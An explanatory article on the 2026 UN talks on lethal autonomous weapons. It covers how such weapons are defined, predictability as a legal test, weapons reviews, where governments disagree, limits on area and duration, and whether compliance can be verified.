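The member countries decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 its task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a binding treaty or voluntary guidelines, so governments could work on the content before deciding which it would be.

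The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report overnight on 4–5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the report as non-binding but a possible basis for treaty negotiations.

The report characterises an autonomous weapon by what it can do. On the last afternoon the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that neither the designer's purpose nor the weapon's main function matters, according to an unofficial transcript from the UN. A drone that can find and attack targets on its own therefore counts as an autonomous weapon even if its owner plans to keep a pilot in charge. He also distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel have picked out and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction.

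The Convention's review conference, held every five years, ended early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and the conference settled on "develop". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

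A month earlier, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had supported a call for negotiations. The assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they don't oblige any state to join a treaty.

### How unpredictability became a legal test

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. At the November conference it contrasted such weapons with a bullet, which follows a predictable path. The law of war sets no general standard of predictability for weapons, so the ICRC's argument depends on three duties that the law does impose on anyone who plans an attack.

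The duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't choose each target, so can comply only by knowing what the weapon is likely to attack. The duty of precaution requires the commander to take feasible steps to spare civilians, so the commander must know where the weapon tends to fail and be able to keep it away from there or stop it.

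Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The commander has to forecast both. Suppose that in tests a weapon hits a radar in 95 attacks out of 100 and a passing vehicle in the other five, and that vehicles on the road carry four civilians on average. If everyone in a vehicle dies, the expected harm is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 deaths per attack, which the commander can weigh against the value of the radar. If nobody has tested the weapon in conditions like those of the attack, the commander faces deep uncertainty and has no such figure to weigh.

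The experts' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), turned this reasoning into a rule against using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks governments to keep this rule, which it treats as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

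The July 2026 draft also required a weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations objected to terms in one paragraph because they weren't agreed terms in the law of war and had no shared interpretation. He probably meant these four. The adopted version dropped all four, along with references to design and development, as Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

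The ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects appears to remain in the text. The ban was paragraph 32 in July, and on the final afternoon Türkiye's delegate still listed paragraph 32 among those that reflect existing legal duties. If so, commanders must still anticipate what a weapon will do, but the text no longer includes an instruction to designers to make that possible.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

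Designers may still face the question through legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

A legal review covering "some or all circumstances" requires more testing if the weapon relies on machine learning. A rifle works in much the same way in a desert and a forest, but a drone that recognises vehicles may not, so a lawyer reviewing the drone needs test results from both.

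Retraining makes the review harder still. The December draft called for a new review when a modification significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Pentagon lawyers have ten days to review defences against drones. If engineers retrained a weapon's model every week, lawyers who took the full ten days would still be reviewing one version when the next arrived. Governments would have to decide which updates are minor enough not to need a review, or approve a range of updates in advance and check that each one falls within that range.

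Article 36 binds only parties to the protocol, which Türkiye and the United States are not. Türkiye said it would conduct reviews only according to its own obligations. The United States nevertheless requires legal reviews under Directive 3000.09. *Box IV* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argued for a treaty that made the draft's measures on reviews and testing compulsory.

### Where governments disagree

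The main positions in autumn 2026 were as follows.

| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Spend up to five years drafting non-binding guidelines on how existing law applies |
| Russia | No new bans or restrictions; each state decides how to exercise human control |
| China | Develop rules within the Convention, under a mandate acceptable to all |
| United Kingdom | Continue within the Convention, under a mandate with broad support |
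| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | Negotiate binding rules now |

Most of these positions come from statements at a September preparatory meeting, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The American timetable comes from WGCU. China spoke for only a few sentences and committed to very little. Britain spoke mostly about procedure and didn't say whether it would let software choose targets without a person's approval.

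Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the experts' text. Of these, 66 were members of the Convention, just over half of its 128 members, but the consensus rule lets any one member block a decision.

The United States said the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when states should review modified ones. France, which was willing to negotiate a treaty, also listed reviews of modified weapons as unfinished, along with the technical details of testing, so the American request may not have been a way of stalling. Austria, speaking before either of them, said that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not settle the open questions. It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, so more time might produce the same deletions.

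Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention, as governments did for landmines. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned that splitting the talks across several forums could deepen divisions, and India prefers the Convention because it includes the major military powers. A treaty written elsewhere could contain a strict test of predictability, but it would probably not bind the countries building most of the weapons.

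### How predictable is enough

No draft sets a numerical threshold for predictability. Under the July version, weapons should be "adequately" predictable, and what counts as adequate depends on what a weapon would hit by mistake. An error rate tolerable among warships on the open sea would be unacceptable in a town.

Artillery shows that the law can't require commanders to foresee every impact. Shells from the same gun scatter. In a simple model where half of them land within 100 metres of the aim point, the share landing more than r metres away is 2 to the power of −(r/100)², so about 6% land more than 200 metres away and 0.2% more than 300 metres away. The crew can't predict where the next shell will fall, but they can judge the danger to a village 300 metres from the target.

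An autonomous weapon could pass the same test if its users knew its pattern of errors. That pattern is harder to establish, because a recognition model's errors don't become rarer with distance from an aim point. If the model mistakes buses for missile launchers, the weapon may attack one anywhere in its search area. Gunners can also use tables to correct for wind and temperature, but no such table exists for unfamiliar camouflage.

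Soldiers would fail a strict test of predictability. Their commanders can't foresee everything they will do, and a soldier's explanation of a shooting may be wrong or dishonest. The law allows for this partly because soldiers can be held responsible. According to the December draft, the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

That justifies treating soldiers and weapons differently, but it doesn't show that soldiers harm fewer civilians. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, but he gave no figures. If tests under the same conditions proved him right about a particular weapon, banning it because it was hard to explain would lead to more civilian deaths.

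Being able to explain a system's behaviour is also different from being able to predict it. Patriot's hand-written rules were open to inspection, yet nobody foresaw the chain of events that killed the pilot of the F/A-18. By contrast, engineers might accurately measure a neural network's error rate on one narrow task without being able to explain any single answer. A ban on opaque models could therefore prohibit some predictable weapons and allow some unpredictable ones. Explanations are more useful after an accident, when investigators need to find the fault and decide who was responsible.

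### Limits on target, area and duration

The December draft also proposed limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. These limits reduce the harm from errors even if nobody knows the error rate.

Suppose a group of drones searches for missile launchers in a region with two similar-looking civilian trucks per square kilometre. In tests, the software mistakes 1% of such trucks for launchers. In battle, dust raises this to 20%.

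| Search area | Similar trucks | Mistakes at 1% | Mistakes at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km² | 600 | 6 | 120 |
| 10 km² | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 1 km² | 2 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

A commander who relied on the tests and allowed the wide search would expect six mistakes and get 120. With a 10 km² limit, the same misjudgment would lead to four mistakes. A limit of two attacks would allow at most two wrong attacks in any row. Shorter missions also help because fewer new trucks drive into the area before the search ends.

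The ICRC also wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank's status rarely changes, but a civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops and stops being one when it returns to civilian use. A weapon that had learned to recognise the bus as a target could then destroy it with civilian passengers aboard.

The ICRC would ban all autonomous attacks on people. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, told WGCU that current technology can't interpret the context as a person would. The July draft contained neither this ban nor the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

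Limits on target type still depend on the software recognising the type. The Patriot systems used in 2003 were meant to attack only missiles, which are military by nature, but they still shot down two allied jets. Limits on area, time and number avoid this problem because a position sensor, a clock and a counter can enforce them, although jamming can mislead a satellite-based position sensor. These limits can make a weapon less effective, since a drone confined to 10 km² may never find a mobile launcher. They also leave some risk to civilians, because even a small area can contain a school. They therefore work best alongside a test of predictability, with the tightest limits on the weapons whose behaviour in local conditions is least certain.

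### Whether anyone could verify compliance

An inspector can't tell from the outside whether a drone needs a pilot's approval, because the difference may be a line of software that the owner can change after the inspection. Defining weapons by capability helps a little because the inspector doesn't have to prove the owner's intent, but the capability still depends on the code. Türkiye said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

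Checking an error rate would be harder, because foreign inspectors would have to repeat the thousands of trials that an army's own evaluators need. Armies are unlikely to lend their weapons to rivals for these trials.

Breaches of limits on area and duration leave more evidence. A weapon can record when it was activated, where it flew and how many times it attacked, and wreckage far outside a declared zone would be suspicious. But the army that fired the weapon usually holds the records. The December draft left investigations to each state's own mechanisms, and the Pentagon had not published its findings on the Minab strike nearly nine months later.

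Rules that outsiders can't verify may still influence armies that want to obey the law, because their lawyers and trainers will apply them. A treaty may even influence countries that don't join it. WGCU reports that the United States stayed out of the landmine treaty but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile, though it doesn't show that the treaty caused this. Landmines are easier to monitor than autonomous weapons, because people find them in the ground years later. The wreckage of an autonomous drone may look the same as the wreckage of one whose pilot chose the target.
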